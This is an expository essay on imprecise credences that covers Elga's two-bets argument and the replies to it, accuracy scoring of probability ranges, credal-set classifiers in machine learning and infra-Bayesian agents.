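### Rules that allow too much or too little

Under E-admissibility and maximality, A is optional because it is worth taking if H has probability 0.1 and not if H has probability 0.8. B is optional for a similar reason, so a person may reject both. Levi accepted this consequence because he thought that nobody has to use the same distribution in both decisions, and that requiring it would make judgements of probability too rigid. Seidenfeld replied that "cowards may be rational" to a definition he had heard attributed to General George Marshall, that a coward is someone who would take neither side of such a bet.

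A stricter rule is to bet by the midpoint of the range. The midpoint of 0.1 and 0.8 is 0.45, which makes A worth $3.75 and B worth $1.25, so the person accepts both. But the rule also sets an exact price for every ticket, and Elga raised this difficulty in the toothpaste example.

The midpoint rule also fails to make people bet as if they had a single distribution, a point that Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, credits to the philosopher Sarah Moss. In Quaeghebeur's blood-group set, for example, the midpoints are 1/3 for A, 1/3 for B and 1/2 for O. Someone who prices a ticket on each group separately at its midpoint would pay about $1.17 for three tickets, exactly one of which will pay $1.

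Elga therefore looks for a rule that forbids rejecting both bets but leaves B optional when the bookmaker offers it alone. One candidate rule is that choices narrow beliefs, so a person who rejects A drops every model that favoured it. Their range for H shrinks to 0.6 to 0.8, and they take B. Elga objects that this changes their opinion without any evidence. For example, someone unsure about rain would become confident of rain by choosing to wear a poncho, or confident of dry weather by choosing a suede jacket.

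Another candidate rule leaves beliefs alone but requires anyone who rejects A to plan to accept B, and then to follow the plan. Elga objects with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. In one situation she has rejected A and is now considering B. In another, the bookmaker has only ever offered her B. Her beliefs about rain and the possible gains and losses are the same in both, so Elga concludes that rationality can't require her to take B in one and leave it optional in the other. If breaking a plan loses her no money, a rule against doing so is arbitrary.

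Under the last candidate, each rejection is permissible on its own, but rejecting both bets in sequence is irrational. Elga thinks this candidate fails for the same reason, because Sally would avoid irrationality only by treating B differently in the two situations.

### Working backwards from the second bet

Elga had listed Γ-maximin among the rules that can permit rejecting both bets, because it rejects A alone (lowest value −$5) and B alone (lowest value −$7.50). But the person knows that B is coming, and can work out what they will do about it:

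| | Lowest expected value if they accept B | Lowest expected value if they reject B | Γ-maximin's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| They have accepted A | $5 | −$5 | Accept B |
| They have rejected A | −$7.50 | 0 | Reject B |

Accepting A therefore leads to a certain $5 and rejecting it leads to nothing, so the person accepts A and then B. Sahlin and Weirich defend the rule against Elga in *Unsharp sharpness*, and Elga concedes in the errata that it escapes the original criticism. The Sally objection also fails against the rule, which requires her to decline B in both of her situations.

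Chandler proves in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that this works for every credal set if the person remembers their first choice, knows their own beliefs and is certain they will follow the rule. If the lowest probability of H is above 0.4, B is worth taking under every model, so a person who rejects A will take B. If the lowest probability is 0.4 or less, rejecting A is worth no more than zero under the model with that probability, while accepting A is worth at least $5 under every model.

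Chandler also shows that E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance still permit rejecting both bets, even for someone who looks ahead. These rules leave the later choice about B open, so the person can't work out what they will do. Suppose they think they are equally likely to take B or decline it, whatever they do about A. In the model where H has probability 0.8, accepting A is then worth $0 and rejecting it is worth $5. Rejecting A is therefore permissible, and so is rejecting B afterwards.

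Γ-maximin has problems of its own. According to the errata, it sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information, as with the player who would rather not see the painted coin. Bradley (2019), in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories*, adds that it is too precise, because it ranks every pair of options although one reason for using sets was to leave some options unranked.

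### Rules that treat the two choices as connected

Bradley examines three other rules that prevent the double rejection. Under Rohan Sud's rule, people must avoid any first step that could lead to a sequence that is best under no model. Rejecting A could lead to rejecting both, so the person must accept A. Under Rinard's rule, it is indeterminate whether rejecting A is permissible, and likewise for B, but rejecting both is definitely wrong because it is not permissible under any model in the set.

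Moss compares imprecise credences to moral dilemmas. Someone torn between two duties has to act on one without having settled that it outweighs the other. Similarly, a person with a credal set identifies with one of its models and acts on it. They may come to identify with a different one, but this takes a real change of mind, which usually involves time and effort and is unlikely in the few seconds between Elga's two bets. If months passed between the bets and the person agonised over the question, Moss thinks rejecting both might not look irrational.

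The freedom to switch models matters to this view. Lennertz (2022) asks in what sense a person lacks a precise credence if they must always act on the same model in their set.

Bradley objects that these three rules can't explain the common bets on Ellsberg's urn. Suppose the choice between I and II depends on one draw and the choice between III and IV on another, with the marble replaced in between, and the person must make both choices before seeing either result. The common pair of bets is then among the best only in the model with exactly 30 blue marbles, where all the pairs tie. If II paid a cent more, it would be better than I in that model too, but someone who dislikes unknown odds is unlikely to switch for a cent.

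Maximality, applied to whole plans instead of single choices, forbids rejecting both of Elga's bets but permits the Ellsberg pair, I and IV. Rejecting both A and B is worse than accepting both under every model. Choosing I and IV has an expected win of $100 under every model, and no other pair of bets does better under all of them. Once II pays the extra cent, however, choosing II and III is worth slightly more than choosing I and IV in every model with at least one blue marble, so maximality forbids the Ellsberg pair if the set contains only such models.

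### Choices nobody can predict

*Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour* (Mahtani, 2016) defends Elga's two-bets argument against every reply that relies on people predicting what they will do. Mahtani's example is whether it will rain in London at midday on a distant New Year's Day. Offered a 45-cent ticket that pays $1 if it rains, most people would waver and then decide on a whim, and they could easily have decided the other way with the same evidence and preferences. The choice is like having to say, after a brief look, whether a large jar holds at least 150 sweets.

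Mahtani takes this instability to be the typical sign of an imprecise credence. For a person with a range of 0.1 to 0.8 who has rejected A, taking B is like paying 40 cents for a $1 ticket. That price is well inside the range where they act on a whim, so they can't predict whether they would take B and can't reason backwards from that choice when deciding on A.

The strengthened challenge is to find a rule that allows this instability but still makes rejecting both bets irrational. The narrowing proposal fails this challenge. Suppose that at ten o'clock a person buys two tickets that each pay $1 if it rains, one for 50 cents and one for 51 cents. The bookmaker then loses the slips and offers both tickets again five minutes later. An ordinary person might now decline both. But under the narrowing proposal, every remaining model gives rain a probability of at least 0.51, so declining the 50-cent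 ticket would be irrational. The planning and sequence proposals can meet the challenge by treating A and B as one project, and the first offer and its repeat as separate projects, but they still have to answer the Sally objection.

Defenders of Γ-maximin can reply that the rule describes how people should choose, and that people who follow it don't waver. Mahtani argues that wavering was part of the evidence for imprecise credences, so a theory in which rational people never waver loses some of its support.

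The same instability is also a problem for Elga. If people can have precise credences and still bet on a whim, their precise credences don't explain why they wouldn't reject both bets. But if precise credences rule out such betting, nearly everybody is irrational in the everyday sense. Mahtani concludes that the puzzle has no easy solution.

### Planning ahead

In July 2026 Vasco Grilo posted a summary of the paper on the EA Forum, where the discussion of Elga's argument focused on planning. Evan LaForge argued that someone who knows bet B is coming faces one choice among four options, and that taking both bets beats taking neither, however likely H is. Maximality rejects taking neither, so this would settle the matter if the bookmaker asked for a single answer covering both bets. But in Elga's set-up the person answers twice, and LaForge accepted that the proposal is close to the sequence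 rule.

Michael St Jules suggested a way to choose the first bet without predicting the second. Whatever the person will later do about B, four combinations are possible:

| | Would take B after rejecting A | Would decline B after rejecting A |
|---|---|---|
| Would take B after accepting A | $5 against bet B: no ranking | $5 against nothing: accepting A is better |
| Would decline B after accepting A | Bet A against bet B: no ranking | Bet A against nothing: no ranking |

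Accepting A is clearly better in one combination and clearly worse in none, so St Jules ignores the unranked combinations and accepts A. Grilo objected that imprecise credences were supposed to leave A optional. St Jules replied that they do when A is the only bet on offer, but needn't when the person knows that B will follow.

This answers Mahtani's challenge for Elga's two bets, since someone who expects to decide about B on a whim can still see that accepting A is the safe first step. It requires a rule beyond maximality, which is to ignore the unranked combinations. It also fails in some other sequences. Suppose a person must first go left, where they choose between a certain $1 and bet A, or right, where they choose between nothing and bet A plus $1. If they go left, they may end up with bet A when they could have had it with an extra dollar. If they go right, they may end up with nothing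 when they could have had a dollar. Maximality permits each of these later choices, so neither first step is safe. Bradley notes that Sud's rule also fails in problems of this type, which the economist Peter Hammond described in 1988.

A commenter called simon, working with an AI model, connected the dispute to a theorem of Hammond's. By that theorem, people act like maximisers of expected value with a single distribution if, in every possible sequence of decisions, their choices depend only on the available consequences, they carry out their own plans, and they treat each remaining decision as new, whatever they did before. Elga's remarks about Sally amount to an argument for the last condition.

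### Which premise carries the weight

Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and reject the claim that a rational person must accept one of the bets. On their view, a theory of choice is at fault if it requires people to take a sure loss, but not if it only permits them to. This is a reasonable standard for judging theories, and it suits rules that leave many choices open, but it is a weak defence of the person who rejects both bets. That person could see in advance that they were giving up $5 for nothing, and even Mahtani, who expects that imprecise credences can be defended, calls rejecting both bets stupid.

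The argument is most vulnerable in its claim that no acceptable rule forbids rejecting both bets. Γ-maximin forbids it, as Elga concedes. If Γ-maximin is unacceptable, the reasons are its pessimism and its treatment of information, which are separate complaints. People who prefer a more permissive rule still have to deal with the principle that Sally's past can't matter.

That principle is plausible for someone whose preferences settle what to do about B. Keeping to a plan could then mean acting against those preferences, and it is hard to see why a person who cares only about money should do that. But someone with a wide credal set regards both taking and declining B as permissible, so keeping to a plan to take it never requires them to choose something they think is worse. They can use their earlier choices to settle what their beliefs leave open. In the left-or-right example, they would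 go right and then take the bet with the extra dollar. This doesn't answer Elga's question of why Sally would be irrational if she dropped the plan. But her credal set doesn't force her to lose the $5, and she can easily avoid losing it.

The argument mainly tests rules for choice, because neither a credal set nor a single distribution determines any bets until a rule connects it to action. A person with a precise credence of 0.5 in H values A and B at $2.50 each, but they will also reject both if they refuse any single bet worth less than $3. Elga can reply that maximising expected value is the natural rule for a single distribution, whereas sets have several possible rules and none is generally accepted. This is an advantage for precise credences, because a theory of belief is less useful if it gives little guidance about action.

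The two-bets argument bears on belief only if rational beliefs must come with a satisfactory rule for acting on them. Someone who treats credences as judgements about what the evidence supports can reject that link. They could keep the set as their opinion about H and bet using one distribution from it, which would protect them from the bookmaker, but they would have to admit that their choice of distribution was arbitrary.

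## Whether a range can be scored for accuracy

People can judge an opinion by its accuracy, meaning how close it comes to the facts. Weather forecasters have been graded this way since the 1950s, and some philosophers think that accuracy explains every rule of rational belief. If ranges of probabilities scored well for accuracy, their defenders would have an argument that doesn't depend on any rule for betting.

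### The Brier penalty

The best-known measure of accuracy is the Brier penalty, which for a forecast of p is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. A lower total is better.

Suppose a forecaster's credence in rain is 0.7. If they announce q, their expected squared-error penalty is 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q² = 0.21 + (q − 0.7)². This is 0.21 for announcing 0.7 and 0.22 for announcing 0.6 or 0.8, so the forecaster does best by announcing their actual credence. Some other measures lack this property. If the penalty were the distance from the truth, 1 − q if it rains and q if it doesn't, the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.42 for announcing 0.7 and only 0.30 for claiming to be certain of rain.

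A score is strictly proper if every forecaster expects to do best by reporting exactly what they believe, and worse by reporting anything else.

### Why no single number works for ranges

In 2012 Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved that no strictly proper score for lower and upper probabilities exists if the score is a single number and similar forecasts get similar scores. For a simple case, suppose a score uses the Brier penalty for precise forecasts and gives some range a penalty of a if the event happens and b if it doesn't. If √a + √b is at least 1, some precise forecast does at least as well as the range whether or not the event happens, so a forecaster who believes the range has no incentive to report it over that precise forecast. If √a + √b is less than 1, the range does better than some precise forecast in both outcomes, so a forecaster who believes that precise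 probability is better off reporting the range.

If a range receives penalty a when the event happens and b when it doesn't, a precise forecast p scored by squared error never receives a larger penalty than the range as long as (1 − p)² ≤ a and p² ≤ b. These conditions require p to lie between 1 − √a and √b, which is possible whenever √a + √b is at least 1. Someone who holds the range can then announce p instead without risking a larger penalty.

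If √a + √b is below 1, some forecasters with precise credences expect a lower penalty for reporting the range than for reporting their own credence. For example, a forecaster with credence √b/(√a + √b) expects a penalty of √(ab) for reporting the range and √(ab)/(√a + √b)² for reporting honestly, which is larger because its divisor is below 1. If a or b is zero, a similar forecaster is easy to find. So either someone who holds the range has no reason to report it, or someone with a precise credence has a reason to lie.

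For example, suppose the range receives a penalty of 0.25 whether or not the event happens. The square roots of the two penalties add up to exactly 1, and the only single probability that does at least as well as the range in both cases is 0.5, which also receives 0.25 either way. The range and a forecast of 0.5 therefore always get the same score. Lowering both penalties to 0.16 would give a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.5 an incentive to report the range instead, and raising both to 0.36 would make 0.5 the better forecast whatever happened.

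Every natural way of extending the Brier penalty to a range such as 0.3 to 0.8 has one of these defects:

| The score charges the range for | If the event happens | If it doesn't | √a + √b | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its more accurate end | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.5 | Someone with credence 0.6 expects to pay 0.06 by announcing the range and 0.24 by being honest |
| Its midpoint | 0.2025 | 0.3025 | 1 | The range scores exactly like 0.55 |
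| The average of its two ends | 0.265 | 0.365 | 1.12 | A forecast of 0.55 costs 0.0625 less either way |
| Its less accurate end | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.5 | Every number from 0.3 to 0.8 does at least as well either way |

### What accuracy can justify

Schoenfield (2017), in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, uses results of this kind to argue against philosophers who want to derive all the rules of belief from the pursuit of accuracy. Schoenfield argues that they can't also claim that someone who knows only that a coin's chance of heads is between 0.05 and 0.95 must have that whole range as their credence. Schoenfield assumes that nobody can be required to hold one state of belief if another is at least as accurate however things turn out. For any range, some precise credence meets that condition, so accuracy can't require the range.

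A single number may be the wrong way to measure the accuracy of a range. Schoenfield has a second proof, based on symmetry, that covers this case. A range from 0.05 to 0.95 should be exactly as accurate after heads as after tails, and so should a credence of 0.5. So if the range were more accurate than 0.5 after heads, it would be more accurate after tails too, and 0.5 would be certain to be less accurate, even for someone who knew the coin was fair. Schoenfield concludes that the range is never more accurate than 0.5, whether accuracy is measured by a number, a set of numbers or something else.

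If no range is ever certain to be less accurate than a precise credence, then 0.5 is never more accurate than a range centred on it. So accuracy can't explain why someone who knows that a coin is fair should have a credence of exactly 0.5. Schoenfield thinks that people who want accuracy to explain this should deny that ranges are permissible. They can adopt an accuracy measure that scores 0.5 above the range.

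Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield argue in *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily* that a tie between a range and a number has another odd consequence: standard accuracy-based approaches let a person switch back and forth between the two without new evidence. The three propose an alternative, based on a theory of educated guesses, that lets people move arbitrarily from a range to a number but never from a number to a range.

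None of this shows that ranges are irrational. It shows that if they are rational, accuracy in this sense isn't the reason.

### Which assumption to give up

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, consider the options for someone who wants to keep both ranges and accuracy. Letting the score jump between similar forecasts doesn't help much, because it would have to jump almost everywhere, and infinite penalties for some forecasts don't help at all. Joyce would replace the single score with a range of penalties, so that a range from 1/3 to 2/3 would have penalties from 1/9 to 4/9 when the event happens. But Schoenfield's second proof covers measures like this for ranges centred on 0.5.

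Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane also gave up scoring a range with a single number. Their score has two parts, and the second counts only when the first is tied. It is strictly proper for ranges on a single event. But Schoenfield notes that under this score 0.5 is more accurate than a range centred on 0.5 whichever way the coin lands, so someone who wants to be accurate still has no reason to use a range.

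Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler would instead drop the "strict" part of strict propriety. In their view, a rational person must see their own credence as reasonable but needn't see it as the only reasonable one. Someone whose credence in rain is 0.9 doesn't have to think that 0.901 is irrational. The drawback is that, under a few common-sense conditions, every score of this kind must give a range the same score as a single number inside it or at its edge. If that number is the midpoint, a range from 0 to 1 scores the same as 0.5.

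They accept this because they think the case for ranges was always about the quality of evidence. In one of their examples, a historian knows that President Chester Arthur wore mutton chops, and another man believes it only because he thinks every nineteenth-century president did. The two beliefs are equally accurate, but the historian's has much better support. This is a good answer for anyone who accepted ranges because of thin evidence, but it doesn't help someone who thinks evidence matters only as a means to accuracy.

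### Measuring the distance from chance

Carr tries a different route in *Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence*. The usual measures compare a credence with the truth, which counts as 1 or 0. Carr compares it with the objective chance. Suppose a coin's chance of heads could be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. The table gives the squared distance from each possible chance to the nearest and the furthest number in three states of belief:

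| State of belief | If the chance is 0.2 | If it is 0.5 | If it is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.09, 0.09 | 0, 0 | 0.09, 0.09 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 0, 0.36 | 0, 0.09 | 0, 0.36 |
| 0 to 1 | 0, 0.64 | 0, 0.25 | 0, 0.64 |

Carr's rule has two steps. The first compares states by their nearest numbers and rejects a state if another does better at some possible chance and no worse at any other. This eliminates 0.5, because the two ranges contain every possible chance. The second step compares the remaining states in the same way by their furthest numbers, and it eliminates the range from 0 to 1. The range from 0.2 to 0.8 survives, as defenders of ranges wanted.

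The result depends on the order of the steps. If the rule compared the furthest numbers first, 0.5 would rank best. Comparing the nearest numbers first gives more weight to including the true chance than to staying close to it, and someone who doesn't already favour ranges has little reason to accept that.

Chances also change. Once a fair coin has landed out of sight, the chance of heads is 0 or 1, so the rule would demand a range from 0 to 1 where 0.5 seems right. Carr's remedy is to compare credences with a whole sequence of chances at different times. (Carr builds the argument on behalf of others, and doubts that evidence ever requires a range.)

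### When an imperfect score is good enough

*Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts* (Konek 2023) accepts the theorem but argues that it does not matter for every purpose. The paper describes a belief by the bets it makes acceptable, and adds up the errors of accepting bets that lose and passing up bets that win. The total is a single number, so some forecasters will score better by misreporting their beliefs.

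That can be useful. If a forecaster is so afraid of error that their ranges are almost uninformative, a score that rewards slightly narrower ranges may draw out information they would otherwise withhold. Public health officials might want the opposite, and reward experts for sounding more cautious than they are. Konek also points out that programmers who train neural networks to give ranges need a smooth numerical penalty, whether or not it is strictly proper. These are good reasons for someone designing a score, but they don't give the forecaster a reason to believe a range.

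People already score ranges in practice. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention funded a hub that collected forecasts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths from teams around the world. By November 2021 its organisers were combining the ten models that had scored best over the previous 12 weeks, with more weight for better records. For a forecast from l to u, the score started from this penalty:

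penalty = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome falls outside the range)

Suppose α is 0.1 and a team forecasts 1,000 to 1,400 admissions. Its penalty is 400 if the outcome falls inside the range, and 400 + 20 × 100 = 2,400 if there are 1,500 admissions. Raising the top of the range by one adds 1 to the penalty but removes 20 if the outcome is above the new top, so the team lowers its expected penalty by raising the top until the chance of a higher outcome is down to 5%. By the same reasoning, the bottom should go where the chance of a lower outcome is 5%.

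A team with one model therefore does best by reporting that model's 90% prediction interval. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the interval describes a single distribution. Konek says the hub treated these intervals as lower and upper expected values, but the score doesn't reward teams for revealing how far several models disagree.

### Paying forecasters for honest ranges

Since 2024, machine learning researchers have looked for ways around the theorem that take into account the person who will use the forecast. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, begin by proving a more restrictive version of it. If an honest report must do at least as well as any other report under every model in the forecaster's set, the only scoring rules that qualify give every forecast the same score.

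Their solution replaces the fixed score with a share of whatever the user gains by acting on a weighted average of the models in the reported set. The user chooses the weights. If the forecaster knew them in advance, they could report that average alone and do just as well, so the user announces only a probability distribution over possible weights and draws the actual weights after receiving the report.

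Suppose a forecaster's range for rain is 0.3 to 0.8, and the user will pick a point at random between the two reported ends and pay according to its Brier penalty. The forecaster judges the payment for each point by the credence at the same relative position in their own range. If the user's draw lands 40% of the way up, for instance, the forecaster uses a credence of 0.5. With an honest report, the drawn point always equals that credence. Reporting the single value 0.55 instead would raise the expected penalty by 0.021 on average.

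The scheme gives forecasters an incentive to report their whole range only if they use the user's weights to judge their expected penalty, which means letting someone else settle what their own beliefs leave open. Suppose they instead judge by each model in their range separately, as someone following maximality would. At any fixed credence, the random draw adds 0.021 to the average penalty for reporting the honest range and nothing to the penalty for reporting 0.55. Reporting 0.55 is then better under every model, as we would expect from the theorem.

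Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, give up strict propriety for any one decision. They assume that the data come from a set of distributions, such as the populations of the 50 US states. The user chooses an action from the forecast by Γ-maximin, and the forecast's score is the expected loss of that action under whichever distribution in the set makes it highest.

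By this standard, reporting the true set is never worse than reporting anything else, but it may not be better. If the probability of rain is between 0.2 and 0.4 and the user will carry an umbrella only above 0.9, a forecast of 0.3 leads to the same action and the same score as the full range. But for any forecast that differs in substance from the true set, the true set does strictly better in at least one decision. Ranges are therefore most useful to a forecaster who doesn't know what people will use the forecast for.

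### Calibration

A precise forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance of rain. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) extends the idea to ranges by checking that the number of events falls between the sum of the lower probabilities and the sum of the upper probabilities. Someone who forecasts a 0.2 to 0.4 chance of rain on each of 100 days passes if it rains on 20 to 40 of them.

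Someone who forecasts 0 to 1 every day always passes, so calibration needs a separate reward for being informative.

Fröhlich and Williamson define calibration by analogy with insurance. In the analogy, the forecaster also insures the user against losses from acting on the forecast, at a price equal to the worst expected loss that the forecast implies. The forecast is calibrated if the insurer breaks even in the worst case. With precise probabilities, the forecast that leads to the best decisions is also calibrated, but with sets it may not be, because a single well-chosen distribution may lead to the best action while understating the resulting loss.

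Researchers tested this on census data from the 50 states, where the task was to predict who had a job. They compared a set of 50 simple models, one per state, with several single models, most of them trained to do well in the worst state. They scored each forecast under four different weightings of the two kinds of mistake. On new data, the set had the highest worst-state loss under three of the four. Under one weighting, its loss was 0.127 per person, against 0.105 for the single model trained for that weighting.

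The set almost never understated future losses, while the single models sometimes understated them wildly. Someone who only had to choose an action would have done better here with one of the single models, but anyone who also had to set money aside for mistakes would have had more reason to trust the set.

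## Machine-learning systems that use sets of models

A neural network trained to classify patients by condition usually outputs one probability distribution over the possible conditions. A 60% based on thousands of similar patients looks the same as a 60% for a patient unlike any in the training data. Several research groups have therefore built classifiers that output a credal set, and some have tested them against single models.

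### How a classifier produces a credal set

The simplest method is to train several networks on the same data from different random starting points and treat each output as a model. Here are made-up outputs from three networks for one patient:

| | Healthy | Flu | Sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Network 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Network 3 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Bounds | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.10 to 0.30 |

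One option is to keep the three outputs and all their averages. Another is to keep only the bounds and admit every distribution that fits them, which gives a larger set. For example, the larger set contains 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, which is not an average of the three outputs because only network 2 gives flu a probability as high as 0.30.

The choice can affect treatment. The next table uses the costs of right and wrong decisions from a simulated clinic in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*:

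| Action | Cost if healthy, flu, sepsis | Expected cost, average of the networks | Highest expected cost, networks and their averages | Highest expected cost, everything within the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send home | 0, 4, 20 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| Treat for flu | 6, 1, 14 | 6.6 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Intensive care | 8, 4, 2 | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.6 |

Γ-maximin, which here means choosing the action with the lowest worst-case loss, leads to sending the patient home if the set contains only the networks and their averages, and to admitting them to intensive care if the set contains every model within the bounds.

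Networks trained on the same data can also make the same mistakes, and then their agreement is little evidence that they are right. Another approach keeps every model that explains the training data nearly as well as the best one, much like the cutoff rule for discarding models that predicted badly. A network's likelihood is the product of the probabilities it gave to the correct labels. Timo Löhr and colleagues proposed in 2025 to keep networks whose likelihood is at least a fraction α of the best network's. Searching all possible networks is infeasible, so they train a few varied networks and stop training each one when it reaches the required likelihood. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* needs only one trained network and measures how far that network's raw score for each class can shift before the likelihood falls below the cutoff.

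The risk-averse paper's own method weights each training example between 0 and 1 by its closeness to the new input, as measured inside the network, and adds up the weights for each class. It then keeps the distributions under which those weighted counts are at least α times as likely as under the best-fitting distribution. Suppose all the nearby examples are healthy patients and α is 0.95. If their weights add up to 2, the upper probability of any other condition is 2.5%. If they add up to only 0.01, because nothing in the data is close, the upper probability is 99%.

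In *Epistemic Deep Learning*, Manchingal (2025) trains a network to assign probability to groups of classes, such as "flu or sepsis", as well as to single classes. The credal set gets wider as the network assigns more probability to groups.

### Measuring the uncertainty in a set

A hospital that wants a doctor to review the most doubtful cases has to rank them, and a credal set doesn't come with a ranking. González-García and colleagues propose three measures:

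- Total uncertainty is 1 minus the highest lower probability of any class.
- Aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness that would remain even if the right model were known, is 1 minus a model's largest class probability. Each model gives its own value, so a set gives a range.
- Epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the right model, is half the widest gap between the bounds on any class or group of classes.

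For the patient above, total uncertainty is 0.50, aleatoric uncertainty runs from 0.30 to 0.50, and epistemic uncertainty is 0.10.

The researchers compared these measures with older ones on 64 datasets, using ten random forests (a standard type of classifier) for each. They withheld the predictions with the highest uncertainty first and recorded the accuracy of the rest. The scores below summarise accuracy over all rates of withholding, out of 100, for the 59 datasets with at most ten classes:

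| Ranking by | New measure | Measure based on entropy | Measure based on counting possible classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric uncertainty | 89.2 | 89.2 | 83.8 |
| Epistemic uncertainty | 86.8 | 79.5 | 87.1 |
| Total uncertainty | 88.6 | 88.4 | |

The new measures matched or nearly matched the best alternative each time. The new epistemic measure took 0.004 seconds per dataset, while the two older ones took about 9 seconds each. The class-counting measure has to consider every possible group of classes, so the researchers did not run it on the datasets with more than ten classes.

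Among the new measures, epistemic uncertainty was the worst guide to which predictions to withhold, even though it is the part of uncertainty that a single model can't measure. That may be because the test cases came from the same source as the training data, so there was little epistemic uncertainty to detect.

One bad model can also distort a set's uncertainty estimates. When the researchers added a model that always predicted the same class with certainty, withholding the predictions rated most uncertain made accuracy worse. If a fourth network predicted flu with certainty for every patient, our patient's total uncertainty would jump from 0.50 to 0.90 and the epistemic part from 0.10 to 0.45, although the other three networks still predict "healthy". Because the networks have no weights, the three that agree can't offset the fourth. A likelihood cutoff would remove the fourth network,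 because it gave probability 0 to the correct diagnosis of every training patient without flu.

### Where sets beat single models

In the simulated clinic, the researchers judged each method by its average cost and its tail cost, the average over the worst cases, such as the worst tenth. Their rule sets a threshold using separate data, ignores costs below it, and applies Γ-maximin to the excess. They designed the clinic to be a hard test. A quarter of septic patients looked almost healthy, and another 15% had unusual symptoms that appeared almost only in healthy people in the training data. That data included 6 septic patients with these symptoms, while their true frequency would have produced about 120.

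A single network that minimised expected cost had a tail cost of 10.2 and an average cost of 1.63. Using the credal set based on nearby examples with the new rule cut the tail cost to 6.7 but raised the average cost to 1.97. This seems a good trade-off when the worst cases are septic patients sent home.

The same rule also lowered the tail cost when applied to the single network's probabilities or to bounds from ten networks, but the average cost was about three times as high because the rule sent nearly everyone to intensive care. The local set's advantage also depended on the gap in the data. With 30 of the unusual septic patients in training instead of 6, the single network's tail cost fell to 7.4, and the bounds from ten networks did slightly better than the local set, at 6.36 against 6.49.

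The researchers also tested whether credal sets widen for unfamiliar images. They trained models on photographs of ten kinds of object, then measured how often each method was more uncertain about a random image from a different collection than about a random familiar one. On one collection, the figure was 93.1% for the local set, 91.8% for bounds from ten networks, and 85.9% for the method that shifts one network's scores. When the familiar images were blood cells and the unfamiliar ones came from a breast-imaging collection, the figure was 98.3% for the local set and 2.5% for the bounds from ten networks. Those bounds almost always showed more uncertainty about the blood cells, which the networks had trained on, than about the breast images.

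In a simulated driving task, a short road crossed three hazardous squares, each with a 10% chance of a crash. Taking this road was worth 20.4 points on average and ended in a crash 27% of the time, while a safe detour was worth 14 points. The planners had records of between 1 and 50 past crossings of each hazardous square. One planner used the observed crash rates to maximise expected reward. It kept taking the short road and averaged 19.1 points. The planner with credal sets took the detour every time and never crashed. A third planner used the observed rates but was designed to limit its worst outcomes, and it drove into a hazardous square whenever the records showed no crashes there. After eight safe crossings, it estimated the crash risk as 0, while the credal set still allowed a risk of up to 21%.

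The credal planner gave up about five points a trip to avoid crashes, and whether that is a good trade depends on how bad a crash is. It also needed a lot of evidence about the detour. Even after it had seen 1,000 safe crossings of each ordinary square, the worst-case crash risk over the detour's 25 squares was 4.6%. With only 20 safe crossings of each, I calculate from the same formula that the risk would be 91%.

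Training ten networks takes roughly ten times as much computation as training one. The local method avoids most of this computation because it needs only one network and one extra pass over the training data. All but one of the methods compared could then produce sets for the full collection of test images within seconds. Choosing a prediction from each set takes further computation, because the rule has to search for the prediction with the best worst case.

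Using sets of models can also make predictions vaguer. As α approaches 0, the set approaches the vacuous set and the risk-averse rule gives every class the same probability. On microscope images, low values of α did well on tail loss but much worse on average loss. With α at 1, which leaves only the best-fitting model, average loss was lowest on clean images but grew quickly as the researchers corrupted them. Manchingal proposes a single score that adds a prediction's distance from the truth to a penalty for imprecision, but the user has to choose the weight between them.

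### Infra-Bayesian agents

A Bayesian learner's usual guarantees assume that the true environment is among its hypotheses. This is unlikely to hold for an agent surrounded by people and machines as complex as itself. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, lets each hypothesis describe the environment only partly, as a set of models, and chooses the plan with the best worst case over that set.

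The members of the set are slightly more general than probability distributions. Each consists of a distribution, a scale λ and an offset b, and it values a plan at

λ × (expected reward under the distribution) + b

The offset matters for learning. Recall the painted coin, where every model valued a commitment to buy a 40-cent ticket paying $1 on heads at 10 cents, yet a player who looked first refused it. An infra-Bayesian player scales each model by the probability it gave to the side that showed, here 1/2, and keeps as an offset whatever the plan would have earned on the other side:

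| Value in cents after "X" shows | Model with x = 0.2 | x = 0.5 | x = 0.7 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | −10 + 20 = 10 | 5 + 5 = 10 | 15 − 5 = 10 | 10 |
| Refuse | 0 + 20 = 20 | 0 + 5 = 5 | 0 − 5 = −5 | −5 |

The player buys, as planned, so looking at the coin does no harm. But this requires the player to care about what would have happened if the coin had shown its other side. Elga's principle that Sally's past can't matter seems to rule this out.

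In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a working agent for simple repeated choices and compared it with Bayesian agents. When given a single distribution, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent.

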